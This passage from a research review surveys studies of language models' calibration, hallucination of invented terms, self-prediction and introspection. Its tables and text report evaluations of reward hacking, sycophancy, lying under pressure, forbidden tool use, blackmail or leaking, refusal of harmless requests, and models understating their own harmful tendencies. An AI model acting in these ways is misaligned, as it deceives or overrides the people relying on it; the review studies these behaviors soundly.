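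The form of the question can change the result even within one model. *Different Facets of Verbalised Overconfidence* (Mazzaccara, Bertolazzi and Bernardi, 2026) tested the small model Qwen3-4B on short puzzles about hidden objects. For example, a stamp is in a yellow, white or black case, and it is not in the black one, so it could be in either of the other two. On 300 puzzles of this type, the model wrongly expressed certainty 14% of the time when it replied in a sentence, where it could write "might", 27% when it could reply "I don't know", and 80% when it had to rate its confidence from 1 to 5.

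The researchers then found features inside the model that are active when it expresses uncertainty, and strengthened 20 of them on the puzzles it had got wrong. This corrected 32 of 34 errors in sentences, turned 30 of 82 wrong answers into "I don't know", and changed only one of the 241 wrong ratings. The features that lead this model to write "might" therefore have almost no influence on the number it reports. Part of the 80% may come from the wording, because a model could reasonably give a 5 to mean that it is certain the puzzle has no answer. The study also covers only one small model with its reasoning switched off.

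### Invented terms

Invented terms exposed Mistral-7B's false claims about Spanish words, and they can also expose false claims in answers to open-ended questions. For *HypoTermQA* (2024), Uluoglakci and Taskaya Temizel had GPT-3.5 invent terms from common words, searched the web to discard any that were in use, and wrote questions that paired an invented term with a real one. One example mentions two language models, Platypus, which exists, and Wolf, which did not at the time. GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 70B gave valid answers to fewer than 6% of these questions. In most of the other answers, the models treated the invented term as real and described it. The questions were unusually misleading because each was worded as if both terms were real.

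*PhantomBench*, from June 2026, measures separately whether models claim that an invented term exists and whether they are willing to describe it. It has more than 60,000 invented terms and names, such as "entermolecule chemistry" and a holiday called "Octave of Florian". It tested 21 models in all, with questions about whether each term exists, what it means, and when and where it originated. Another language model judged whether each reply abstained, and every reply that did not was counted as a hallucination.

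Six widely used open models, with 7 to 12 billion parameters, answered questions about the whole collection. On average, they treated the concept as real 16.2% of the time when asked whether it exists, and 33.4% of the time when asked what it means. Overall rates ranged from 7.3% for Llama 3.1 8B to 73.3% for Gemma 3 12B.

The gap between 16.2% and 33.4% matters for self-assessment because "Does this term exist?" resembles "Do you know this term?" much more than "What does it mean?" does. A tester who asked only whether terms exist would conclude that these models make false claims about half as often as they do when a user assumes the term is real. The gap was larger in some stronger models. On a sample of invented terms, Gemini 2.5 Pro accepted 2.8% when asked whether they exist, but explained 35% when asked what they mean.

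Larger models did not always do better. Qwen 3 models generally improved with size up to 14 billion parameters, but the 32-billion-parameter model did worse. Llama 3 70B explained 51% of the sampled terms, compared with 26% for the 8-billion-parameter version. The reasoning models tested tended to invent meanings more often, although gpt-oss-20b did so less at its medium reasoning setting than at its low one. All of these models are older than the current generation, so the rates are weak evidence about GPT-6 or Gemini 4.

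A model can have a low rate on invented terms simply because it often declines to answer. The three models that abstained most on invented concepts, Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen 2.5 7B and Qwen 3 8B, also tended to abstain more on common real ones. Many models were still selective, abstaining far more often on invented concepts than on real ones. This selectivity corresponds to discrimination on yes-or-no claims, and testers can measure it only if they include both invented and real concepts.

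Abstentions could also contain errors. The researchers read 64 of them closely and found that 11 contained false information about a related concept.

Researchers disagree about whether invented terms can stand in for rare real ones. Fan and colleagues had found that models often decline questions about fictitious items but give false answers about obscure ones. In *PhantomBench*, abstention rates for invented and rare concepts correlated at 0.755 across 64 combinations of model, question and item type, compared with 0.322 for invented and common concepts. The two results are compatible, because models that abstain more often on invented terms tend to abstain more often on rare ones too, but every model could still make false claims at a higher rate about rare terms than about invented ones.

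The scoring rule is also strict in some cases. One of the invented terms is "levamisole dermatitis". Levamisole is a real drug that can damage the skin. A model that explains the term as a skin reaction to levamisole has made a reasonable guess, but the benchmark counts that answer as a hallucination.

### Predicting success at programming

Barkan and colleagues asked models to estimate their success on short programming tasks. All the models overestimated it, but most were better than chance at distinguishing the tasks they could solve from those they couldn't. Newer and larger models were generally no better at this. Claude was the exception, as its later models were less overconfident and better at distinguishing the tasks, although most still did so less well, as measured by AUROC, than several Llama and GPT models.

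A second experiment tested how models behave when their confidence has consequences. The researchers offered each model a series of nine contracts. Solving a task earned a dollar, failing cost a dollar, and declining cost nothing. They chose the tasks so that the model could solve half of them, which meant that accepting every contract would break even on average. After each contract the model accepted, they told it whether it had succeeded.

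Claude 3.5 Sonnet at first accepted most contracts, but by the fifth it was accepting only about half, and its profits rose. GPT-4.1 kept accepting nearly every contract and earned about nothing. Sonnet's AUROC did not improve during the series, so it was no better at recognizing tasks it could solve. Its confidence estimates had ranked tasks usefully from the start, and it earned more because it began declining the ones it was less confident about.

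No model fully corrected its estimates of its own success. Even after repeated failures, each still predicted that it would succeed more than half the time. The models' decisions were consistent with their estimates once the researchers accounted for risk aversion. This suggests that the estimates, though too high, reflect something that also guides the models' choices.

Barkan and colleagues asked ten models to estimate their chance of success after every step of 499 software repair tasks. Only GPT-4o became substantially less overconfident as it worked. The Claude Sonnet models became more overconfident, because their confidence gradually rose even on tasks they eventually failed. Models that reasoned privately before each step did no better than the others.

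### Reviewing finished work

Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, studied harder repairs using 100 SWE-bench Pro tasks, which typically require changes to several files. An agent, a model that can use tools and work through many steps, attempted each task. A separate agent built on the same model estimated the chance of success, either from the task description and existing code or after seeing the finished repair. This second agent could read files but not run tests.

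In a third version of the question, the researchers told the reviewing agent to look for bugs before giving its estimate. They hoped this would counteract a tendency to look for signs that the repair was good.

| | GPT-5.2-Codex | Gemini 3 Pro | Claude Opus 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| True success rate | 35% | 22% | 27% |
| Predicted before the attempt | about 70% | 99% | about 64% |
| Predicted after an ordinary review | 73% | 77% | 61% |
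| Predicted after a search for bugs | about 61% | about 62% | about 47% |
| AUROC before the attempt | 0.62 | 0.53 | 0.64 |
| AUROC after an ordinary review | 0.58 | 0.51 | 0.55 |
| AUROC after a search for bugs | 0.55 | 0.57 | 0.64 |

Ordinary reviews overestimated success by between 34 and 55 percentage points, and barely separated good repairs from bad ones. All three models separated successes from failures slightly better before they had seen a repair, but with only 100 tasks, the differences in AUROC could be chance. In one case, a model put the chance of successfully adding a dark-mode setting to a web browser at 45%, because it was unsure of the exact name the browser engine required. After seeing a plausible repair, it raised its estimate to 82%, but the repair failed.

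Searching for bugs made every model less overconfident. In another example, a one-line repair to a library catalog program also failed. A model doing an ordinary review had given it an 85% chance of working. A model told to look for bugs noticed that another part of the program would still leave out the new field, and gave the repair a 25% chance.

An instruction to find faults helps a model tell good repairs from bad ones only if it lowers the model's estimates more for the bad ones. GPT-5.2-Codex's estimates fell by nearly the same amount for both, 11 points for good repairs and 12 for bad ones. Claude's fell 8 points for good repairs and 16 for bad ones, and Gemini's fell 5 and 18. These differences suggest that the instruction helped Claude and Gemini, but the sample was too small to establish this.

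Recalibration can produce a uniform drop more cheaply. Kaddour and colleagues used a method called Platt scaling, which fits an S-shaped curve to graded results and uses it to convert stated confidence into corrected confidence. If $s$ is the model's estimate, the corrected value is

$$p' = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(as+b)}},$$

where $a$ and $b$ are numbers chosen to fit the results. For GPT-5.2-Codex, this reduced the ECE of ordinary reviews from 0.42 to 0.01, compared with 0.30 for the bug-finding reviews.

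The improvement is smaller than it looks. If $a$ is positive, the curve keeps the estimates in the same order, so AUROC stays at 0.58. The corrected estimates for nearly every task must therefore be fairly close to the true success rate of 35%, much like the estimates from the model that gave 30% for all ten terms. An ECE of 0.01 is also probably optimistic, because in a new sample of 100 tasks, chance alone would usually move the success rate by more than one percentage point.

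Recalibration is still useful when a tester wants a total. She can grade a sample of tasks, fit the curve, and apply it to the rest if they are similar. The results for P(IK) on new tasks show why the similarity matters. *Uncertainty Decomposition for Clarification Seeking in LLM Agents* (2026) similarly finds that several other methods of asking agents for their confidence produce numbers that help to rank tasks but need correction before being treated as probabilities.

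### Whether stronger models do better

Stronger models tend to have smaller calibration errors, but often because they answer more questions correctly, not because they have learned to express doubt. *Provable Limits and Certified Deferral for Verbalized Uncertainty in Small Language Models* (2026) found that median stated confidence stayed between 80% and 100% at every model size tested. Expected calibration error fell with size because accuracy rose toward stated confidence, which hardly changed.

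Figures for much larger models fit the same pattern. Scale AI asks models for their confidence on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of 2,500 very hard questions, and calculates a calibration error that gives extra weight to large gaps between confidence and accuracy. The encyclopedia article *Humanity's Last Exam* reproduces the company's results from February 2026. Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview had 46% accuracy and a 50% calibration error, while Llama 4 Maverick had 6% accuracy and an 83% error. If a model is overconfident throughout, its accuracy and calibration error add up to roughly its average stated confidence. That sum is between 80% and 96% for all eight models in the main list, although the best model was about ten times as accurate as the worst. These figures are secondhand, and the models are no longer the strongest.

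In *Blind Spots*, Suvarna, Desai and Elgohary (2026) asked three models to estimate their chance of completing command-line tasks. On the easier of two benchmarks, the large open model GLM-5.2 overestimated its success rate by 13 percentage points, and two models with 9 billion parameters did so by 22 and 38 points. The predictions again varied less than the results, with predicted success rates of roughly 77% to 86% and actual rates of 42% to 73%. On one task from the harder benchmark, GLM-5.2 and Qwen3.5-9B both predicted an 88% chance of success, but GLM-5.2 succeeded in 26 of 32 attempts and Qwen3.5-9B in none.

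All three models predicted lower success rates for themselves on the harder benchmark, but their predictions fell less than their actual success rates did, so they became slightly more overconfident.

The best evidence of well-calibrated models comes from *ConfidenceBench* (ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues, 2026), which asked 15 models to answer 200 private multiple-choice questions and state a probability for each answer. Some questions, such as the color of a particular kiosk in Madrid on a given day, could be answered only by someone who had been there. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview had the best Brier scores, at 0.103 (lower is better). Guessing at random and stating 25% confidence would score 0.1875, and five models did worse than that. Larger models beat smaller ones from the same generation, but newer models weren't always better, and the recent Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite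 came last with 0.367.

Claude Opus 4.6 was underconfident on all four types of question, so overconfidence is not universal. A volunteer with internet access and one minute per question scored 0.105, almost the same as the best models, but got only 70.5% of the questions right, compared with 82.7% for Gemini 3.1 Pro. Stating 70.5% confidence on every question would have given the volunteer a score of 0.208, and the equivalent figure for Gemini is 0.143. The volunteer's judgments about individual questions therefore improved the score by 0.103, and Gemini's by 0.040. One volunteer is too few for a general comparison with people, but this one seems to have been much better than Gemini at telling which answers were right.

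Discrimination does not improve steadily with capability. In *Also Small Models Can Reasonably Self-Evaluate Their Confidence* (2026), GPT-4.1 was nearly twice as accurate as the small Ministral-3-3B, but the small model's confidence better separated its right answers from its wrong ones on two of three question sets. *Large Language Models Show Metacognitive Sensitivity in Medical Reasoning* (2026) reports an AUROC of 0.92 for GPT-5 on a small set of diagnostic questions, 0.87 for the much weaker GPT-4.1-nano, and 0.64 for GPT-5-nano. GPT-5.5 got every question right, so its AUROC could not be calculated because there were no wrong answers to compare. Its average confidence was 79%, so it was underconfident on these questions.

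A tester may also want to know which subjects a model is good at, but a model with more reliable confidence in individual answers isn't always a better guide to this. *Self-Preservation in Language Models* (2026) reports that Qwen3-4B had better calibration and discrimination than Qwen3-1.7B on individual items, but its confidence was a worse guide to which tasks it did well on. Blandfort and Pawar likewise found no detectable advantage for leading models when they asked about behavior instead of ability.

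Some of the strongest models of 2026 are still overconfident. In *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (2026), GPT-5.6 Sol gave nearly all its answers a confidence of 90% or more, while Claude Fable 5 spread its confidence more widely. In one set of 123 answers that GPT-5.6 Sol gave at 90% or more, its average confidence was 98.5% and it was right 83% of the time. The gaps are larger on long tasks. *Last Step Matters* (2026) found that agents halfway through such tasks had an average confidence of 77%, but only 31% of the attempts succeeded.

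The hardest test so far involved open problems in mathematics. In *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026) asked GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra to list 100 unsolved conjectures in geometric analysis that it had at least a 50% chance of settling, and to give a probability for each. They removed 13 that were already solved or badly stated. The model then worked on the other 87 over about three weeks, with access to the research literature and calculation tools. It predicted that it would settle 61.7% of them, or about 54, but it settled nine. The researchers checked the solutions in the proof-checking language Lean.

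| Stated probability | Conjectures | Settled |
|---|---|---|
| 50–59% | 42 | 2 |
| 60–69% | 19 | 1 |
| 70–79% | 17 | 3 |
| 80–89% | 8 | 3 |
| 90% or more | 1 | 0 |

The Brier score was 0.351, worse than stating 50% for every conjecture. But the AUROC was 0.714, so the probabilities ranked the conjectures better than chance. The model settled four of the 17 conjectures with a probability of at least 75%, compared with five of the other 70. A mathematician with limited time would have done well to start with those 17, but should not have planned on solving most of them. The model often went wrong by treating a plausible reduction to a simpler problem as nearly a full proof.

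The AUROC is imprecise because it rests on nine successes, some of which used the same argument. The design also encouraged overconfidence, because the model chose the conjectures itself and kept only those it rated at 50% or higher, which made conjectures whose chances it had overestimated more likely to be included. A list chosen by people might have produced a smaller gap. Asking a model to name the tasks it can do creates the same problem, because its mistakes about its own ability affect which tasks it names.

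## Whether a model's report is about that model

A model can make an accurate claim about itself without drawing on anything particular to itself. Suppose a model correctly replies that it sometimes invents references. The same is true of nearly every language model, and the model could have learned it from articles about AI. A tester learns something about this particular model from the reply only if a model that never invented references would have replied differently.

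### Privileged access

Privileged access is a way of knowing one's own states that nobody else has. Aoki, Takatsuki and colleagues (2026), in *In-Context Neurofeedback*, give the example of hunger, which you can recognize without observing yourself, while other people have to judge from your face, your words or a medical measurement. They set two conditions for language models. The model must be able to access the information because its internal states encode it, and an observer who has only the input and output text must be unable to infer it reliably.

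*Does It Make Sense to Speak of Introspection in Large Language Models?* (2025) defines introspection more loosely, requiring only that a report be accurate and partly caused by the state it describes. In one example, a model writes a sentence about elephants and then judges from the sentence whether its sampling temperature is high or low. Song, Lederman and colleagues (2025), in *Privileged Self-Access Matters for Introspection in AI*, object that this is like a patient correctly reporting a fever after reading a thermometer, which anyone else could also do. They count a report as introspection only if the model's method is more reliable than any method an outsider could use with equal or less computation.

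In a repeat of the elephant test, four GPT and Gemini models nearly always reported a high temperature when told to write a "crazy" sentence and a low one when told to write a "factual" sentence, whatever the real setting was. The models were no better at judging their own temperature than another model's, and neither kind of judgment was more accurate than chance.

A model could have privileged access and still not represent its own states. *Can LLMs Introspect?* (Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel, 2026) illustrates the difference with two kinds of program. An ordinary program uses the values in its memory, while a "reflective" program can also obtain descriptions of those values and act on them. A language model uses its activations whenever it judges whether a film review is positive, but nobody takes this as introspection. The paper therefore adds a requirement called second-order computation,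 which means that the report must come from a representation of another internal representation. Accuracy can't establish this, because a simple rule that printed "my activations were altered" whenever the activations grew too large might often be right without monitoring anything.

Privileged access matters more than second-order computation to a tester who wants a usable score. If a familiarity signal made a model say "yes" only to terms it could define, the count of "yes" answers would be accurate even if the model had no representation of that signal.

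### Asking about nine behaviors

*Strangers to Themselves*, by Blandfort and Pawar, tests whether a self-report is specific to the model that gives it. The study used nine behavioral evaluations and 12 model entries: six small or medium-sized models, plus Claude Sonnet 5, GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek V4 Pro, each with and without private reasoning. Each evaluation has several conditions, such as the exam subjects in the Capability evaluation. The researchers measured a rate for each condition, such as the share of questions the model got right, and asked the model to predict it. They calculated the correlation between predicted and measured rates. A model that ranks the conditions correctly gets a high correlation even if all its predictions are too low, and one that predicts the same rate for every condition scores zero.

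When the models had only a description of the situation, the average correlation was the +0.04 mentioned earlier. It rose to +0.19 when they could also see their own measured rates on other conditions, and to +0.24 when they could see the exact questions or scenarios.

The improvement could have come from knowledge of AI in general, so the researchers kept the exact items and changed the subject of the question. When they asked what "capable AI agents in general" would do, the answers predicted the model's behavior at +0.28, slightly better than its answers about itself, though the difference could be due to chance. They also averaged the other models' predictions about themselves, and that average predicted the target model's behavior at +0.35.

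| Evaluation | Self, from a description | Self, with exact items | AI agents in general, with exact items | Other models about themselves, with exact items |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capability (exam accuracy by subject) | +0.06 | +0.43 | +0.40 | +0.62 |
| Sycophancy (dropping a right answer when the user disagrees) | +0.03 | +0.37 | +0.43 | +0.43 |
| Reward hacking (choosing a wrong option that earns more points) | +0.02 | +0.29 | +0.38 | +0.53 |
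| DiscrimEval (demographic bias in decisions) | −0.11 | +0.26 | +0.26 | +0.29 |
| PropensityBench (using a forbidden tool under pressure) | 0.00 | +0.06 | +0.43 | +0.28 |
| τ² policy (forbidden changes to airline bookings) | +0.01 | +0.11 | −0.09 | +0.24 |
| τ² transfer (handing the customer to a person) | +0.08 | +0.22 | +0.02 | +0.21 |
| MASK (lying under pressure) | +0.08 | +0.20 | +0.37 | +0.17 |
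| Agentic misalignment (such as blackmail or leaking) | +0.19 | +0.18 | +0.27 | +0.32 |
| Average | +0.04 | +0.24 | +0.28 | +0.35 |

Averaging several models' answers cancels some of their individual errors, which makes the comparison with the +0.35 unfair. In a fairer comparison that used one model's answers at a time, the answers correlated at +0.27 with that model's own behavior and at +0.25 with the behavior of other models. A model's description of itself therefore fitted other models almost as well as it fitted the model itself.

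Models also showed no advantage over other models when predicting their own behavior from past records. Claude Sonnet 4, acting as an outside analyst, read each model's measured rates and predicted the remaining ones at +0.28, compared with +0.19 for the model itself. Because Sonnet might be better at reading such records, six models also read one another's. On average, they predicted their own behavior at +0.24 and one another's at +0.25.

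The question about AI agents in general still addressed the model as "you" when describing the situation, so the model might have imagined itself in that situation and reported the result. Blandfort and Pawar therefore rewrote the descriptions in the third person for the six smaller models and changed only the subject of the final question. Asking about the model and asking about AI in general then gave correlations within 0.01 of each other, both with and without the exact items.

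### How much there was to know

A model can't show self-knowledge on a test where all models behave alike. Blandfort and Pawar estimated how much of each behavior was specific to a model by comparing its measured rates with the average rates of the others. If $r_{\text{pool}}$ is that correlation, and $c$ is the noise ceiling, the specific share is

$$1 - \left(\frac{r_{\text{pool}}}{c}\right)^2.$$

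The noise ceiling is the correlation that a perfect predictor would achieve, given the errors in measuring the behavior. Capability has 20 questions per subject, so a model with a true accuracy of 80% will often score 70% or 90% by chance, and even a prediction of exactly 80% would miss. If the ceiling is 0.90 and the other models' average correlates with the model's measured behavior at 0.88, only about 4% of the reliable variation is specific to the model.

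That is roughly the share for Capability, since most models find the same subjects hard. The share was about 10% for reward hacking and about 97% for the airline policy test. Finding no self-knowledge is therefore more informative for the airline test in one respect. But that test has only seven scored conditions, and the models saw only the opening of a long interaction, which is hard to predict even with good self-knowledge.

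Noise in the measured behavior or in the models' reports doesn't explain the weak results. The researchers excluded combinations of model and evaluation where the behavior was too noisy, and even with the exact items, the median self-prediction reached only 27% of its ceiling. The reports were also consistent, with a correlation of between 0.8 and 0.95 between two halves of a model's repeated predictions (split-half reliability).

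The finding that leading models have no detectable advantage is less certain. On the four evaluations suited to the comparison, their self-reports were better by 0.02, with a 95% interval from −0.12 to +0.17, so a moderate improvement is possible. Blandfort and Pawar wrote down 13 predictions before the final test. Nine held, one held partly and three did not. One of the three that failed was that self-prediction would have an advantage on Capability and PropensityBench, as it had in preliminary data.

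### The flattering shift

Naming the model in the question changed its answers. On the six evaluations where a high rate means harmful behavior, models gave themselves lower rates than they gave AI agents in general, by 15 percentage points when they had only a description and by 9 points when they had the exact items. On Capability, where a high rate reflects well on the model, they gave themselves a higher rate, by 7 points with only a description and by 2 points with the items.

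Models may answer differently about themselves than about AI in general because they tend to state a policy, such as "I would not", when asked "would you", and to estimate a frequency when asked about other AI systems. In the rewording experiment, 72% of the models' answers about themselves were exactly zero, compared with 49% when only the subject of the question changed to AI in general.

A flattering answer can be closer to the truth. On reward hacking, the self-reports from a description were on average 2 points too low, while the answers about AI in general were 31 points too high. On PropensityBench, the self-reports were 42 points too low and the answers about AI in general were 35 points too low.

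*Do Large Language Models Walk Their Talk?* (Andric, 2025) reports a similar tendency. On average, 24 models rated their own altruism at 77.5% but chose the altruistic option 65.6% of the time. The size of that gap is hard to interpret because the first figure converts answers on a seven-point scale into a percentage, while the second counts choices between two options when advising a friend. The two figures would not necessarily be equal even in an honest model.

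### Questionnaires

Other researchers compare models with one another instead of comparing situations within one model. *The Personality Illusion* (2025), for instance, tested 12 models on personality and on five behavioral tasks. Such studies often find a gap between self-description and behavior, but they use questionnaires written for people, and the traits these cover may not describe language models well.

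For *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models*, Contreras (2026) wrote 300 items about language models' habits, such as refusing harmless requests and adding unwanted disclaimers. Twenty-five models answered each item 30 times, in separate conversations. The answers formed five traits, which Contreras named responsiveness, deference, guardedness, boldness and verbosity. The scores were highly reliable by the usual standards.

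Contreras then collected 2,500 replies to ordinary requests. Three language models rated all of them, and 151 people rated a sample of 300. The average correlation between a model's description of itself and the human ratings was 0.09, with an interval from −0.07 to 0.18. The human and machine ratings correlated at 0.51, so the models' behavior did differ in ways their self-descriptions could have matched. People rated guardedness most reliably, yet its correlation with self-description was −0.14. Claude Opus 4.6 described itself as far less guarded than the average model, while people rated it slightly more guarded than average.

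Verbosity scored highest, at 0.40, but with only 25 models the interval included zero. Self-described verbosity also hardly correlated with the number of words a model wrote. For responsiveness, the self-descriptions matched language models' ratings (0.53) much better than people's ratings (0.18). A tester who checked self-reports only against a language model's ratings could therefore judge them accurate when people would disagree.

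### When stated intentions match behavior

Broad personality traits predict specific actions poorly in people too, and psychologists predict those actions better by asking about a specific intention. Kocielnik, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Psychometric Evaluation of LLMs*, tried this with 11 models. Before a card game, for example, they asked each model to what extent it intended to turn over cards carefully. They varied the temperature, the random seed and the instructions, and calculated how closely each model's stated intentions or attitudes correlated with its behavior across those variations.

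| Behavior | Same conversation | Separate conversations |
|---|---|---|
| Honesty about confidence | +0.67 | +0.53 |
| Sycophancy | +0.47 | −0.07 |
| Risk-taking in a card game | +0.22 | +0.12 |
| Implicit bias | −0.59 | −0.66 |

Scores on the Big Five, the most widely used set of human personality traits, predicted practically nothing about the models' behavior, even within the same conversation. Specific questions predicted it much better, but for sycophancy the link disappeared when the researchers put the questions and the task in separate conversations. The models still gave similar answers, but their behavior changed, which suggests that seeing their own answers in the shared conversation had influenced what they did next. On implicit bias, stronger intentions to avoid bias went with more stereotyped responses.

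Only two of the 11 models, Claude 4.5 Haiku and Llama 3.3 70B, kept a clear positive correlation between self-reports and behavior across separate conversations. Giving the models fictional personas made their self-reports more consistent but didn't restore the correlation.

These results are more favorable to self-reports than those of Blandfort and Pawar, but they concern a different question. They show that a model's reports and behavior can change together when a tester changes the setup. An instruction that affects both could produce this by itself, even if the model has no access to itself that an outsider lacks.

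### Training a model to predict itself

*Looking Inward* (2024) provides the best-known evidence for privileged access. Binder and colleagues trained one model to predict features of its own answers and trained a second model on the first one's behavior. The first model predicted itself more accurately than the second did. The second model is a stronger control than an untrained outsider because both models had learned from the first one's behavior.

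The ability was narrow. For some features of longer answers, the models did no better than always guessing the most common behavior. They had no advantage in predicting their own sycophancy, and the training did not clearly improve their performance on other tests of self-knowledge. A likely explanation is that the model internally works out the start of its answer and reads the feature from that, which it can do for a second word but not for a long reply. Singh and colleagues accept that this would be privileged access, but they do not accept that it would require the model to represent its own states.

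Blandfort and Pawar trained four models to report a measured tendency in their own behavior, namely how much more often they affirmed a behavior when "yes" was the affirmative answer than when "no" was. This tendency varies considerably between models. On new categories, the correlation between reports and behavior rose from 0.76 to about 0.95 for a Gemma model, and from −0.17 to about 0.72 for a DeepSeek model. But the training also changed the models' behavior, so a trained model could partly be describing its behavior before training. The gains did not transfer broadly to other behaviors.

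### Reporting preferences learned from choices

A model cannot describe a random preference correctly by relying on general knowledge. Plunkett and colleagues used this idea in 2025, and Atkinson, Plunkett and Bau (2026), in *Identifying Introspection From the Inside*, repeated it with Google's and Alibaba's open models, Gemma and Qwen. They trained models to choose between products on behalf of fictional characters, such as washing machines for Gregor Samsa. Each character had five randomly chosen weights, for features such as noise and price. The value of an option $x$ was

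$$U(x) = \sum_{i=1}^{5} p_i\,\frac{x_i - a_i^{\min}}{a_i^{\max} - a_i^{\min}},$$

where $p_i$ is the weight on feature $i$, $x_i$ is the option's value for that feature, and $a_i^{\min}$ and $a_i^{\max}$ are the limits of its range. The training showed the model only which option to choose and never stated the weights. In a separate conversation, the researchers asked the model how heavily it had weighed each feature, and compared its answers with weights they inferred from its choices.

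Early in training, a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model's choices already followed the intended weights closely, with a correlation of 0.82, but its reports correlated with its choices at only 0.25. Later in training, these correlations rose to 0.92 and 0.83, although the researchers had never trained the model to report the weights. The smaller Qwen models learned to choose well but not to report accurately, and at two sizes the reports tended to be the reverse of the choices.

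Atkinson and colleagues then looked inside the models for differences between accurate and inaccurate reporters. They made 32 pairs of models that chose equally well, with only one model in each pair reporting accurately, and estimated how much each part of the newly trained weights contributed to choosing and to reporting. On a scale where 1 means that the same parts mattered in the same proportions for both tasks, the average similarity was 0.34 for the accurate reporters and 0.08 for the others. In the accurate reporters, the contributions to both tasks peaked at layer 38. In the inaccurate ones, the contributions to choosing peaked at layer 49. Keeping only the parts that mattered most for one task also recovered more of the other task's behavior in the accurate reporters than in the inaccurate ones.

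This is good evidence that a report can share a cause with the behavior it describes. But the two groups' similarity scores overlapped, so the method can't reliably classify a single model. The preferences were also much simpler than most things a tester would ask about. Singh and colleagues also point out that such reports may come from stored knowledge instead of from observing the decision as it happens. A model may have learned that Gregor Samsa dislikes noise, much as it learns other facts about characters.

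### Predicting one's own words

*Me, Myself, and π* (Naphade, Bhargav and colleagues, 2026) presents Introspect-Bench, which tests models that have had no special training. In one task, a model has to say, without reasoning first, what a given word among the first ten of its answer will be. In another, it has to guess a secret word from clues it wrote in an earlier conversation. On average, models predicted their own outputs better than other models did, a difference that would arise by chance about 2% of the time.

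The other models had no training on the target's behavior, so this is a weaker control than the one in *Looking Inward*. A model predicting its own third word can also start from the same computation that would produce the word, while another model starts from its own tendencies. The advantage does reflect information about the model, but it may not extend to anything the model cannot work out this way.

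The benchmark also asks models to predict which side of an ethical dilemma they would take after reasoning about it. GPT-5.2's predictions were closer to its eventual choices than its immediate answers were. Naphade and colleagues found that asking a smaller model for a prediction spread its attention more widely over the text, which they suggest leads to more careful analysis. If so, the predictions could be better because the model thinks more carefully about the dilemma, rather than because it knows more about itself.

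### Injected concepts

In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, Jack Lindsey of Anthropic tested models' reports about their internal states more directly. He added a pattern representing a concept to a Claude model's activations and asked whether it detected an injected "thought". Claude models sometimes detected the injection and rarely reported one when there was none. The text was the same with and without the injection, so an outside reader could not have detected it.

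The model might still have detected only that something was unusual. To test this, Singh and colleagues added a condition in which they told the model in the prompt that it was obsessed with a concept, but left its activations untouched. Llama 3.1 70B and Qwen3-32B could distinguish injections from normal trials, but they also reported injections when only the prompt had changed. Even when given "the text was manipulated" as a third option, the models could not tell injections from altered prompts. Singh and colleagues could not test Lindsey's Claude model, and a more capable model might do better.

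*Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic* (2026) makes a related objection, that a model may detect an injection without being able to identify what was injected. In *A Closer Look at Language Model Introspection*, Rubin, Timmel and colleagues (2026) examined how hard detection is. They changed the activations for one of nine sentences and asked OLMo 3 32B which sentence it was. Early in pretraining, a simple classifier reading the model's activations found the sentence 98.3% of the time, while the model's own answers were at chance (11.1%). By the end of base training, the model was right 89.6% of the time. The classifier beat chance even before the language model had been trained, so an injection leaves an easily found trace. A model that learns to report such a trace may be unable to report subtler parts of its computation. When the researchers injected the pattern at a different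 layer, the finished model's accuracy was only 37.7%.

### Claims about knowledge

Most of this research concerns behavior, preferences or artificial changes to activations. Blandfort and Pawar's capability evaluation is their closest to a test of knowledge claims. Models' descriptions of their own strengths correlated with their exam results at +0.06, while other models' measured results correlated with those exam results at +0.83. A tester trying to find a model's weak subjects would learn far more from other models' exam scores than from asking it. In a preliminary test, all five of the other smaller models ranked Llama 3.3 70B's subjects more accurately than it did.

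Showing models the exact questions raised the correlation to +0.43, but asking them how AI agents in general would do gave +0.40. Models could have produced both answers by judging how hard the questions were. But only about 4% of the reliable variation was specific to each model, so this evaluation could hardly have detected self-knowledge. Models were also asked about whole subjects instead of single facts.

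Song, Hu and Mahowald (2025), in *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language*, tested knowledge more directly in 21 open models. The probability a model gives a sentence is a measure of what it has learned about grammar. The researchers asked the models questions such as whether a sentence was grammatical, then checked whether each model's answers matched its own probabilities better than they matched those of a nearly identical model. They found no convincing sign that models had privileged access to their own knowledge. Similarity between models largely explained any apparent advantage a model had in describing itself.

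Singh and colleagues reached a similar conclusion about facts. In an earlier experiment by Steinmetz Yalon and colleagues, models had to predict which of three levels described how strongly they held a fact, such as that Paris is the capital of France, when the prompt contradicted it. Singh and colleagues trained simple classifiers that were given only two names, such as "France" and "Rome", and nothing from the model's later processing. For Llama 3 70B, the classifier was right 50% of the time and the model itself 46%. For Gemma 3 27B, the figures were 57% and 48%. The names probably indicate how common a subject is, so, as with P(IK), a model's prediction may reflect only how hard a question generally is.

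A model may still have privileged access to single facts about itself. The familiarity features that Ferrando and colleagues found show that a model's activations can carry information about whether it can recall facts about an item. Blandfort and Pawar suggest that training can connect a report to something present in the computation for a single prompt, but not to a rate that exists only across many situations. If they are right, "Do you know this term?" is a better question to ask a model than "How many of these 100 terms do you know?" *Interventional Training Reduces Causal Bypass in In-Context Introspection* (2026) describes privileged access in language models as still under debate, and its results do not settle the debate for models without special training.

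A model that judges only how common a term is could answer correctly for most of the 100 terms. It would be wrong about the terms where it differs from other models, such as a rare term that its training data happened to cover well. If two models answered this way, their counts would be similar even if one knew far more of the terms than the other.

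## How false and unstable claims distort a score

False claims can put the less knowledgeable of two models ahead in a self-assessment evaluation. The argument against scoring models on their own claims has four premises:

1. The evaluation treats a model's claim to know something as a measurement of whether it knows it.
2. A model can claim knowledge it lacks, and nothing in the reply distinguishes that claim from a true one.
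3. The claim can change when the tester samples again or rewords the question.
4. These errors don't cancel out over many questions, and their size differs from model to model.

If all this is true, a model's claims alone cannot establish how much it knows or how it ranks against other models.

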